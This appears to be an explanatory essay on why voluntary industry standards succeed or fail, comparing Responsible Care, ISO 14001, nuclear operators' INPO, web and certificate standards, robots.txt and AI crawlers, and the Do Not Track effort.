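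Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a programme and whether they do the work it requires. "Leaders" do both, "laggards" join without doing the work, "loners" do the work without joining, and free riders do neither. In Responsible Care, the leaders tended to be large chemical specialists such as Dow and DuPont, and the laggards were dirtier firms from dirtier parts of the industry. The free riders were mostly small firms or firms with little chemical production, and Lenox doubts that anyone was much concerned by their absence.

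The laggards did more harm because they benefited from a reputation that depended on the leaders' efforts, and they made it harder for the public to tell the two groups apart. Some clean firms may have stayed out to avoid being associated with the laggards. A large company that refuses to join may therefore be one of these clean firms.

Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized member firms in 1995 that found the same unevenness. Some managers called Responsible Care a "whole new way of thinking", while others said it had changed little except the paperwork. Members were most consistent where the code covered other companies' conduct, and all 16 had started auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft reports a similar split among plants, in which a small group cut its pollution per employee because of the programme and a much larger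 group increased it.

The association's members produced most of the industry's output, and their number was growing. But some of them lagged, so coverage was probably a good deal lower than the members' share of output. The association could not easily tell how much lower, because until 1996 only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual member was progressing.

### ISO 14001

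ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. It sets no limit on pollution, but a site that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibility for carrying it out and pass annual audits. The initial cost ranges from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 US plants subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent in breach of those rules. They used factors including each plant's size, past record, inspections and neighbourhood to estimate how likely it was to seek certification, then used that estimate to correct the comparison between certified and uncertified plants. Plants with middling compliance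 records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied.

Potoski and Prakash found that certification reduced the time a plant spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The uncorrected gap was only about four days, with certified plants in breach 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the inference that certified plants would have done worse than average without certification.

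That inference rests partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect whether it obeys the law only by affecting whether it seeks a certificate. The assumption has some basis, since US clean-air law mostly regulates equipment and reporting, and Potoski and Prakash say their results don't depend on it. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the figure of 25 days.

They suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked when Responsible Care did not, but the later findings on certified chemical plants count against that. The results may instead differ because the two sets of studies measured different things. Obeying the law is a more modest goal than polluting less than the law allows, and regulators were already punishing plants that broke the law. ISO certificates also had a commercial use, since Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that they would require them from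 their main suppliers. This is the kind of members-only benefit that Olson recommended.

Results for other environmental programmes vary too. Potoski and Prakash cite a study in which members of one US government programme substantially cut their releases of the chemicals it targeted. They also cite one in which electric utilities that had promised to reduce carbon dioxide emissions did no better than those that had not.

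### The nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the standard example of a voluntary programme that works. US utilities created it after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, and every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and monitors performance continuously between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that utility staff can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry on a shared system, and that INPO issues a formal "area for improvement" when it finds a serious enough gap.

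The companies INPO inspects also run it. An INPO report published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. The chemical association had a board of executives too, so governance by members can't be the difference between the two.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO. King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and pointed to differences from Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

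Plants also face a threat from insurers. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is critical of the NRC, writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the plants also in effect insure one another, so each has a direct financial interest in how the others are run.

In the simple model of coverage and leakage, utilities that don't compete much lose little business by being careful, and a holdout would lose something essential. No large firm could profitably stay out, and none has done so.

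Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there is no selection bias to correct, but there is also no comparison group to show how a similar plant would have fared without it. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, credits two decades of improvement jointly to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's approach to risk. In its 2026 assessments the NRC placed no reactor in its three worst categories, which fits any of those explanations.

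The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is useful testimony from someone who sees both, but Nieh is not a detached observer, because the NRC and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

After Bhopal, investors marked down the shares of other chemical firms as well as Union Carbide's. This shared risk was enough to create Responsible Care but not to make members carry it out. Nuclear utilities faced the same kind of shared risk, but they also had a regulator that could close a plant and insurers that could refuse to cover one. An industry that adopted INPO's peer reviews without similar outside pressure would probably get something closer to Responsible Care.

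## How did web standards survive dominant browser makers that went their own way?

Unlike INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has no regulator or insurers behind it. Tim Berners-Lee founded it in 1994 to keep the web's formats common to everybody. It publishes its specifications as "recommendations". No law requires browser makers to follow them, and dominant browser makers have ignored many. The common formats survived where somebody could make a holdout lose customers, and they have done much worse elsewhere.

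### Internet Explorer and the Acid tests

Microsoft's Internet Explorer overtook Netscape's browser in about 1998, and by most counts it had around 95 percent of the market by 2003. In the late 1990s, both companies added features that worked only in their own browsers. In 1998 a group of web designers founded the Web Standards Project to press them to follow the W3C's rules. The group estimated that coping with incompatible browsers added at least a quarter to the cost of building a site.

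One dispute was over how to measure the width of a box. Under the W3C's rules, the width a designer sets covers only the contents, and the padding and border are added to it. A box with a width of 300 pixels, plus 20 pixels of padding and a 5-pixel border on each side, takes up 350 pixels. Internet Explorer 5 on Windows included the padding and border in the 300, leaving 250 for the contents. Either rule is reasonable, but a layout designed for one could break under the other. Since nearly all visitors used Internet Explorer, designers made their pages work there first and the faults appeared in rival browsers, so Microsoft suffered no penalty for departing from the standard.

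Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, sized page elements correctly on pages marked as following the standard. Microsoft then released no major new version for five years, and in 2003 it said it would make no more stand-alone versions. In November 2004 the Mozilla Foundation released Firefox 1.0, and three months later Microsoft announced Internet Explorer 7.

The Web Standards Project published a test page called Acid2 in April 2005. It displayed a smiling face, which came out garbled in browsers that didn't follow the standards. No browser passed at first. Apple's Safari passed before the end of the year, but Internet Explorer 7 still failed when it came out in 2006. Acid3, published in March 2008, scored browsers out of 100, and Internet Explorer 8 got 20.

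Rivals probably influenced Microsoft more than the tests did, because it had resumed work on its browser before Acid2 existed. But the tests gave Microsoft a target that anyone could check, and in December 2007 it announced that a trial version of Internet Explorer 8 could draw the Acid2 face correctly. To avoid breaking old pages, it first planned to apply the new behaviour only to pages that requested it, but in March 2008 it decided to make it the default. Opera, a small Norwegian browser maker, had complained to the European Commission three months earlier, and Microsoft's general counsel said the change removed a possible legal issue. Competition, embarrassment and the law all pushed Microsoft toward the standards, and their effects are hard to separate.

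By January 2009 Internet Explorer had about 65 percent of browsing and Firefox 27 percent, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, passed Internet Explorer in May 2012, when each had about a third. Designers could no longer write for Internet Explorer alone, so its departures from the standard now looked like faults in the browser.

The standards also changed to match some of Microsoft's choices. Microsoft had invented the technique that lets a page fetch new data without reloading, which other browsers copied and the W3C later wrote up. The style-sheet rules eventually gained an option to measure boxes Microsoft's way, which many designers prefer.

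### The browser makers leave the W3C

In the early 2000s the W3C wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter one called XHTML. Its planned second version would not have worked with existing pages. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed a rival group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). The journalist Catalin Cimpanu, quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019), attributes the split to the XHTML plans and the W3C's slowness.

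WHATWG's three founders had only a small share of the browser market, and Microsoft, which had most of it, stayed out. Microsoft objected that WHATWG had no patent policy, so a participant might later sue the others for using what that participant had helped to write. WHATWG went ahead without Microsoft. It documented how browsers, including Internet Explorer, already treated existing pages, and added new features that older browsers could ignore. Browser makers could then adopt the specification one piece at a time without breaking existing pages, so Microsoft's absence did less damage than its market share suggests.

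The W3C agreed in October 2006 to work with WHATWG on HTML, and Microsoft took part through the W3C. Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version* (2019) describes the later steps. The W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009, but in 2012 the two bodies began editing HTML separately, each maintaining its own version. WHATWG adopted a patent policy in December 2017, and Microsoft joined Apple, Google and Mozilla in running the group. By then Microsoft's browsers had only a small share of the market.

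In April 2018 all four major browser makers opposed the W3C's plan to approve a new version of the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface through which scripts change a page. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but the new version went no further, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. On 28 May 2019 the W3C signed a memorandum with WHATWG under which WHATWG maintains the HTML and DOM standards (W3C, 2019). The W3C no longer publishes its own versions and instead endorses snapshots of WHATWG's text. On its website, the W3C links to WHATWG's HTML text and says it has replaced every earlier HTML specification.

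The W3C had far more members than WHATWG, but WHATWG's four member companies made the browsers that almost everyone used. The W3C lost its authority over HTML, but the standard survived because it was useful to those companies to agree with one another.

### Website certificates

When a browser opens a secure connection to a site, it checks a certificate, a signed file showing that an encryption key belongs to the site's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Each maker of a browser or operating system keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and visitors see a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else. The authorities and browser makers set common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Changing a rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers.

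The Forum argued at length over how long a certificate should last. A domain can change hands while the old owner still holds a valid certificate for it, which the old owner could use to impersonate the site. Under the rules in force in 2019, an authority could rely on a check of the site's details for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so an error could last four and a half years.

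| Vote | Proposed maximum life | Issuers for | Issuers against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | about a year | 1 | 24 | failed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11 | 20 | failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, already imposed by Apple | 15 | 4 | passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25 | 0 | passed |

The security researcher Scott Helme reported the 2017 count. In 2019 all seven voters on the browser side favoured the change, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), but their votes could not make up for the opposition of the issuers, who sided with their paying customers. Bailey (2019) explained the issuer Entrust's no vote in *Ballot SC22*, calling the security problems hypothetical and citing customer surveys. At the issuer DigiCert, 81 percent of the customers who replied opposed the change, and 70 percent had no automatic way to replace certificates.

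Apple announced in February 2020 that it would impose the limit anyway. Wilson (2020), in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, wrote on Apple's behalf that certificates issued from 1 September could last no more than 398 days. Safari had about 18 percent of the browser market, which Scott Helme thought was enough to make the limit stick. A site wants one certificate that works for all its visitors, and few sites would accept browser warnings for 18 percent of them. Coclin (2020), in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, told DigiCert's customers that the penalty for an issuer that broke the rule could range from a warning to the loss of Apple's trust.

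Entrust (2020) warned its customers that Safari would not trust certificates that exceeded the limit, which Entrust had voted against. Mozilla surveyed the authorities on its list, and all of them planned to comply by the deadline (*Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days*, 2020). An issuer that wants every browser to trust its certificates has to satisfy the strictest browser on each point, so one strict browser can raise the standard for the whole web, unlike under the weakest-link rule, where the least careful participant sets the level for everybody.

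The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) then wrote the limit into the Forum's own rules. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Cisco, which votes on the browser side, supported the shorter limit but abstained because it worried about the precedent of adopting rules that the Forum had already rejected (Purvis, *VOTING BEGINS*, 2020). Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson had also written that she would have preferred the Forum to agree to the change first.

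Breaches of the limit on certificate lifetimes are easy to find because Chrome and Safari accept only certificates that appear in public logs, where anyone can look up how long a certificate lasts. After the deadline, Sleevi pointed out publicly in *GoDaddy* that GoDaddy, a large issuer, had issued several certificates that exceeded the limit. Responsible Care had no comparable public record of which members followed its codes.

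The 2025 vote looks like real agreement. Apple proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of TLS certificates to 47 days, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, five abstaining and none against. GoDaddy and GlobalSign, which had opposed an earlier cut to 398 days, voted for this one, while Entrust abstained. The first reduction, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026.

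The issuers may have given up resisting because Google said in 2023 that it wanted a 90-day limit and might impose it through its own rules. But shorter-lived certificates had also become less of a threat to the issuers, who now sell multi-year plans along with software that replaces the certificates automatically. Apple's action in 2020 may have contributed by giving customers a reason to automate.

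### Symantec

Browser makers have also removed a very large issuer. Symantec, a security software company, had bought several of the oldest certificate authorities, and in January 2015 its certificates made up more than 30 percent of valid certificates. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion list drew attention to suspicious certificates Symantec had issued. Google investigated and wrote that March that the number of improper certificates, initially put at 127, had risen to at least 30,000. At least four outside organisations had been able to issue certificates through Symantec's systems without proper supervision. Symantec called the 30,000 figure exaggerated and said it had wrongly issued only 127.

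Symantec was so large that Google thought distrusting it overnight would disrupt too many sites and teach users to ignore security warnings. Google also noted that when only one browser rejects an authority, people tend to blame the browser. It proposed a gradual withdrawal starting in 2017. After hearing from Mozilla and Symantec, it circulated a final plan that postponed the first removal to April 2018. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set October 2018 as the date for the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision to distrust Symantec as a consensus across browsers.

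A trade association loses coverage when it expels a big member, but the browser makers lost almost none when they expelled Symantec, because its customers could buy certificates from another authority that followed the rules. Expelling a big member is a credible threat when its customers can easily go elsewhere.

### Robots.txt

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 as a way for a website to turn away crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. The site puts a text file at a fixed address listing which crawlers should stay out of which pages. Like the Do Not Track signal in browsers, the file is only a request. Search engines mostly respected it, since they sent visitors to the sites they copied and wanted to stay on good terms with them. AI developers also want the pages, to train models and answer questions, but they send back far fewer visitors.

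Some AI crawlers have ignored robots.txt. In 2024 TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, told publishers that several AI firms were bypassing the file. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare tested the AI search firm Perplexity by setting up new websites that told all crawlers to stay out. Perplexity's service could still answer detailed questions about the sites, and Cloudflare traced some of the visits to a crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the findings. TollBit and Cloudflare both sell protection against crawlers, so they benefit if the problem looks large, but Cloudflare's test was simple enough for others to repeat.

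A browser that misreads HTML shows its own users broken pages, and a certificate issuer that breaks the rules can lose every customer. But a crawler that ignores robots.txt still gets the page, and if its users notice any difference, it is a better answer. A developer that obeys robots.txt gives up material that less scrupulous rivals keep.

Sites can also block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Blocking works only against crawlers that a site can recognise, and it does little against Google. In 2025 a site could not keep its pages out of Google's AI summaries without also limiting what Google showed of them in ordinary search results, which few publishers can accept.

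The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying since early 2025 to agree on something more precise. Its AI Preferences group is working on a vocabulary for sites to state which uses they object to, and on a way to attach those statements to pages. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. A summary of its November 2025 meeting on the group's website said that it was "back to square one" after a final call for objections failed. The April 2026 draft of the vocabulary, edited by Keller and Thomson, warns that its contents do not reflect consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by November the group had nearly settled what "AI training" means and had provisionally agreed on "search". It was still arguing about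 what to call the use of pages to answer questions after a model has been trained.

At the end of October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic bypassed the group, much as the browser makers had bypassed the W3C. They said they would support a single opt-out from AI training, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had drafted. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts a general label for the purpose, such as AI training, on the robots.txt line that normally names a crawler, so a site would no longer have to list every AI crawler by name. Because the format stays the same, many existing crawlers could read the new instruction immediately. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper expects that it could become the standard in practice if site owners adopt it, since all four companies have promised to support it by 2027.

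Southern (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* that the companies are handling the instruction differently. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also stop Gemini, the company's AI model, from consulting the site's pages when it answers questions. Microsoft will stop honouring two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, and a site that still relies on them then will lose its protection.

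WHATWG's members had a reason to follow their own standard, because pages would otherwise break in their browsers, but an AI developer could quietly ignore the opt-out without breaking anything. The European Union supplies some pressure to comply. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but it is a way of complying with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Smaller crawlers and developers outside the code still have little to lose by ignoring the opt-out.

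A holdout may also have a good reason to refuse such a standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the IETF's work because automated access to public pages also supports useful tools for finding, preserving and analysing information (Noble, 2026, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*). An archive, for example, also ignores an owner's request when it copies a page the owner doesn't want preserved.

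### Chrome as gatekeeper

Apple used its position to impose a rule that most security specialists wanted. A browser maker can also use its position to help itself, and Google has had more opportunity to do this than any company since Microsoft. Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of browsing. In 2020, Microsoft gave up its own browser engine for Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Opera and several smaller browsers also use Chromium. Apple and Mozilla maintain the only other widely used engines.

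Google can therefore release a feature before it becomes a standard, even if it never does. Chrome lets web pages connect to Bluetooth and USB devices. Apple and Mozilla have refused to add this because they consider it unsafe, so pages that depend on it work only in Chrome and browsers built on the same code. Netscape users similarly had trouble with pages that depended on Internet Explorer's proprietary features.

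Google earns most of its money from advertising, which sharpens the conflict of interest. Its newer rules for Chrome extensions, known as Manifest V3, removed a method that the most powerful ad blockers used to inspect and stop individual requests. Google argued, correctly, that an extension able to read all of a user's traffic is a security risk. Mozilla kept the old method in Firefox, so users who cared could switch, though Chrome's market share suggests that not many did.

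Google does not always get its way. In 2023 its engineers proposed a system that would let websites ask for proof that a visitor's browser and device were unmodified. Google dropped the plan within months, after critics including Mozilla feared that sites would use it to shut out ad blockers and unfamiliar browsers. Google could change the rules for its own extensions on its own, but this proposal would have changed the web for everyone, and it met much more opposition.

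The certificate rules look less self-serving, although Google may have a conflict of interest there too because it issues certificates itself. The evidence against Symantec was public, and Mozilla and other browser makers reached a similar conclusion. Browser makers also have good reason to care about certificates, since false ones harm their users and long-lived ones bring them no revenue.

Search is different, because a rule that helped publishers could hurt Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the entire search market. Both companies support the October opt-out. Cooper points out that the opt-out gives sites no equivalent way to state a preference about search.

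## Why did voluntary limits on web tracking fail, and what replaced them?

Most commercial web pages load material from several companies. A news page might fetch an advert from an advertising network, whose server stores a cookie, a small file holding a unique number, in the visitor's browser. When the same person later opens a recipe site that uses the same network, the browser sends the network that number and the address of the page. Over months, the network builds a list of pages the person has visited and uses it to choose adverts. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2013), testimony to a US Senate committee, cites a newspaper's test in which the top 50 websites put over 3,000 tracking files on one computer.

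Do Not Track was the main attempt to let people refuse web tracking. Like robots.txt, it was a request that recipients could ignore, and nearly all did.

Do Not Track began in 2007, when consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for a list of tracking companies that browsers could block, modeled on the Do Not Call list that protects people from telemarketers. The request failed. In 2009 the researcher Christopher Soghoian and Mozilla's Sid Stamm built a simpler version, in which the browser only asks not to be tracked. Stamm made the first prototype in a few minutes (Hoyt, 2020, *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*). Soghoian wrote in 2011 that the far harder question was how advertising networks would respond to the browser's request, since none had agreed even to look for it.

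### What the browser sent and what the site was supposed to do

When a user switched the Do Not Track setting on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, whether for the page itself or for an advert inside it. "DNT: 0" meant that the user agreed to tracking. If the user had made no choice, the browser was supposed to leave the line out.

W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defines the Do Not Track signal and a way for sites to reply, but does not require sites to change what they do. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) describes what honouring the signal would involve. Under the compliance document, the news site could still record what its visitors did there, but could not pass those records to outside companies that the rules barred from collecting them. The advertising network could not connect the visit with the same person's visits to other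 sites, but it could still show an advert chosen to suit the page instead of the person.

The network could still track users who had explicitly consented and keep data that no longer identified anyone. It could also collect what it needed for billing, security, fixing faults and limiting how often a person saw the same advert.

The site was then supposed to reply with a code, such as N for no tracking, T for tracking within the rules or D for disregarding the request. A site that disregarded the request had to explain why in its privacy policy. These rules applied only to sites that claimed to follow the document. Users had little way of checking a site's reply, because a browser could see whether a network had set a cookie but not what the network kept in its own records. Gizmodo pointed out in 2018 that a telemarketer who ignored the Do Not Call list risked a fine of up to $16,000 per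 violation, while a site that ignored Do Not Track risked no penalty.

### Nine years of negotiation

The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, revived the idea before the Senate in July 2010, and the agency formally recommended it that December. Firefox and Internet Explorer offered the setting in early 2011, and Chrome was the last major browser to add it, in November 2012. The W3C's working group, which included advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy campaigners, first met in September 2011.

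At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an umbrella body for advertising trade associations, promised to make browser signals work within nine months. In April 2013, Brookman told the Senate that only a handful of third-party companies responded to the signals at all.

Meanwhile Microsoft had announced, on 31 May 2012, that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. According to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), the working group agreed in June that browsers should not send it by default, but Microsoft went ahead. Roy Fielding, an Adobe engineer who edited the specification, changed the widely used Apache web server to discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. In October, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the DAA said its members need not honour automatic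 signals, which it considered "browser-manufacturer choice". Yahoo announced the same month that it would ignore them too.

In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the DAA's proposed text. The DAA quit in September, writing that the group could no longer produce a workable solution. Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as co-chair, replied that he saw no path to a standard that both advertisers and privacy campaigners would actively support, Pfeifle reported for the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

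Yahoo, the first large technology company to honour the Do Not Track signal, stopped in 2014, saying that no single standard had emerged. eWeek's *Yahoo Backs Away From 'Do Not Track' Despite Its Promise* (2014) noted the irony that the W3C had published a near-final draft days earlier. Twitter stopped in 2017, also citing the lack of an industry standard. Google never honoured the signal on its own sites, although its browser could send it, which made it something like a nominal member. By 2018 the most prominent sites still complying were Pinterest and Medium. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019) wrote in the W3C's announcement that adoption "has not proceeded".

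### Was it Microsoft's fault?

In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed campaigners, officials and industry representatives, all of whom described Microsoft's decision to turn on the opt-out signal by default in its browser as a disaster for the group. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate an opt-out because they expected most users never to touch the setting. Now they stood to lose a large part of their audience at once. One participant also saw the move as an attempt to gain an advantage over Google, which depends on advertising far more than Microsoft does.

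The group had already agreed that a Do Not Track signal sent by default didn't count. Advertisers could therefore have ignored the signal from Internet Explorer 10 and honoured it from other browsers, as the DAA had promised to do by November 2012, but they mostly ignored it from every browser. Most still ignored it after Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015. Microsoft gave them a good excuse and may have hardened their position, but honouring deliberate signals would probably have been expensive for them too. A quarter of American adults said in a 2018 survey that they used Do Not Track, and 9 percent of visitors to Gizmodo's group of sites had it switched on.

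Another explanation is that the parties never agreed on what "tracking" meant. Privacy campaigners wanted the signal to stop companies from collecting a person's browsing history. Advertisers wanted it to stop companies from using that history to choose adverts, and in 2013 they proposed leaving even that to their own separate opt-out tool. In *The Trouble with ID Cookies*, Narayanan (2012) described the two aims as visions with vastly different practical consequences.

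Members of the group also disagreed about facts. Yahoo's representative argued that scrambling a user's identifying number made the data anonymous, while academics from Princeton and Stanford replied that the data were still personal if anyone could work out whose they were. One industry representative said that accounting law could require companies to keep detailed browsing records for seven years. Tene and Hughes found that the group had still not defined tracking after more than two years.

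It did so in the end. The final text defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. The W3C published a full set of rules for compliance in April 2016, and hardly anyone adopted them. The dispute over definitions therefore helps to explain why the talks dragged on, but it can't be the whole reason for the lack of adoption. (Advertisers who had left in 2013 were, admittedly, unlikely to welcome a definition that others had settled without them.)

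### What the advertisers stood to lose

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who helped to design the Do Not Track signal, thinks advertisers had no reason to agree. He told Gizmodo that the threat of federal legislation brought them into negotiations in about 2011. As the threat faded, he said, the long negotiations helped advertisers by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" and making a law look unnecessary.

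The coverage model supports the same conclusion. When every firm joins, each gains B − *c*, its benefit minus its cost. Firms get some of the benefit of a shared database or a safer product, but when advertisers stop tracking people, nearly all the benefit goes to those people. So B − *c* is negative for advertisers even at full coverage, and no agreement will last, with or without a large holdout.

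The main benefit advertisers could expect from restraint was avoiding a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost a firm 10, and that voluntary restraint would cost it 3 and prevent the law. If the firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a law, restraint saves it an expected 5, more than the 3 it costs. At 10 percent, restraint saves an expected 1, which is less than it costs. And if attending meetings makes a law less likely, attending without restraint is better than either restraint or doing nothing, since it costs almost nothing.

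Reeves, who worked on marketing software at IBM, reached a similar conclusion from the industry's side in *Online Advertising, BATNAs & the Failure of Do Not Track*. Reeves argued that the campaigners had not considered how well advertisers would do without a deal. Political support for regulation in the United States was weak, and tracking was already moving beyond cookies to "fingerprinting", which recognises a browser by its combination of fonts, settings and other details. The campaigners had little to offer advertisers and few alternatives to a deal.

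According to an article reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, a growing number of privacy advocates in the talks had come to believe that the appearance of a good-faith debate was helping the industry avoid regulation. They had stayed because they feared being blamed if the talks collapsed. The government kept issuing warnings. In 2013, FTC chair Edith Ramirez said she was not willing to wait endlessly, but a Senate bill that would have told the agency to write rules on tracking never left committee.

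### Two earlier attempts

If the fading threat of a law was the main cause, the same thing should have happened to a programme that had no dispute over browser defaults. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) is a reasonable test. Advertising networks announced it in November 1999, at an FTC workshop on online profiling. Members promised to tell people about tracking and to offer an opt-out, which was itself a cookie. In July 2000 the FTC endorsed the plan but also asked Congress for a law to back it up. It reasoned that although members accounted for over 90 percent of the industry by revenue and adverts served, only a law could reach the rest, including any members who dropped out later.

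Congress passed no such law. In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a report for the campaign group World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived copies of its website. The later figures in the table come from the NAI itself.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | none |
| November 2000 | 12 | none |
| November 2001 | 5 | none |
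| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| December 2009 | 35 | not stated |
| 2012 | nearly 100 | not stated |

The often-repeated claim that the NAI shrank to two members is therefore correct if it means full members. Associates were members in name but did not have to follow the principles. In 2007, when the FTC scheduled another workshop, several companies joined or said they would. The Network Advertising Initiative (2021) counted 35 members by the end of 2009, the year the FTC published new principles for the industry. Membership was close to 100 by the time of the Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Compliance Report* (2012), when the FTC was pressing for Do Not Track.

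Dixon blames the collapse on the loss of outside pressure, and the dates fit. But the dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 also led many advertising companies to close or merge. One of the 12 members in 2000 was already a division of another. Full membership also began to recover in 2004, before the FTC returned to the subject, and some of the later increase must be due to the growth of online advertising. The pattern supports Narayanan's explanation but doesn't prove it.

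The NAI's enforcement weakened as well. It appointed TRUSTe, a company that certifies privacy policies, to handle complaints. TRUSTe at first published how many complaints came in and what they were about. From 2003 it reported only those it had resolved, from 2005 only a total, and from September 2006 nothing. In 2005 TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, which it was supposed to oversee. People who cleared their cookies also deleted their opt-out, and the opt-out did not cover newer tracking methods. As with Responsible Care, anyone who judged the NAI by its list of members would have overestimated what it achieved.

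The W3C had tried before, with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which it started in 1997 and finished in 2002. P3P worked in the opposite direction from Do Not Track. A site published its privacy policy in code, and the browser compared the policy with the user's preferences and could block the site's cookies if the two didn't match. Websites and browser makers each saw little point in supporting P3P until the other did.

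Microsoft broke this deadlock by building P3P into Internet Explorer and blocking some cookies by default. Thousands of sites, including some of the most popular, got around the block by posting bogus policies. No other major browser adopted the system, and most Internet Explorer users did not know it existed.

P3P had an agreed specification and the support of a powerful browser maker, so missing definitions and weak browser support do not explain its failure. Internet Explorer could not check what a site did with people's data and had to rely on the site's own description. A gatekeeper can enforce a rule that its product can check. When Apple limited the lifetime of website certificates, for example, Safari could read the expiry date on each one.

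### Browser makers stop asking

Browsers can control which cookies they accept. Apple's Safari began limiting cross-site cookies in 2017, and Firefox started blocking known trackers by default in 2019. Mozilla told Gizmodo that it wanted protections that did not depend on sites choosing to respect users. In early 2019 Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari. Few people used the signal, so sending it made a browser easier to fingerprint.

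The prospect of blocking had more effect on advertisers than the talks did. Jonathan Mayer, the Stanford researcher who worked on Do Not Track from the start, told Tene and Hughes that the advertising industry hinted at concessions when browser makers seemed about to crack down. Reeves had predicted that the companies with the most technical resources would win an arms race over blocking, but he was thinking mainly of add-ons such as AdBlock. Apple could match the advertisers' resources, and it earned little from the tracking it blocked.

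Apple went much further on the iPhone. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same person in different apps. Apps could once read it freely, but since April 2021 Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy has required them to show a standard message asking permission to track. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the identifier. Apple also forbids apps to track those users by other means, and can remove apps that do.

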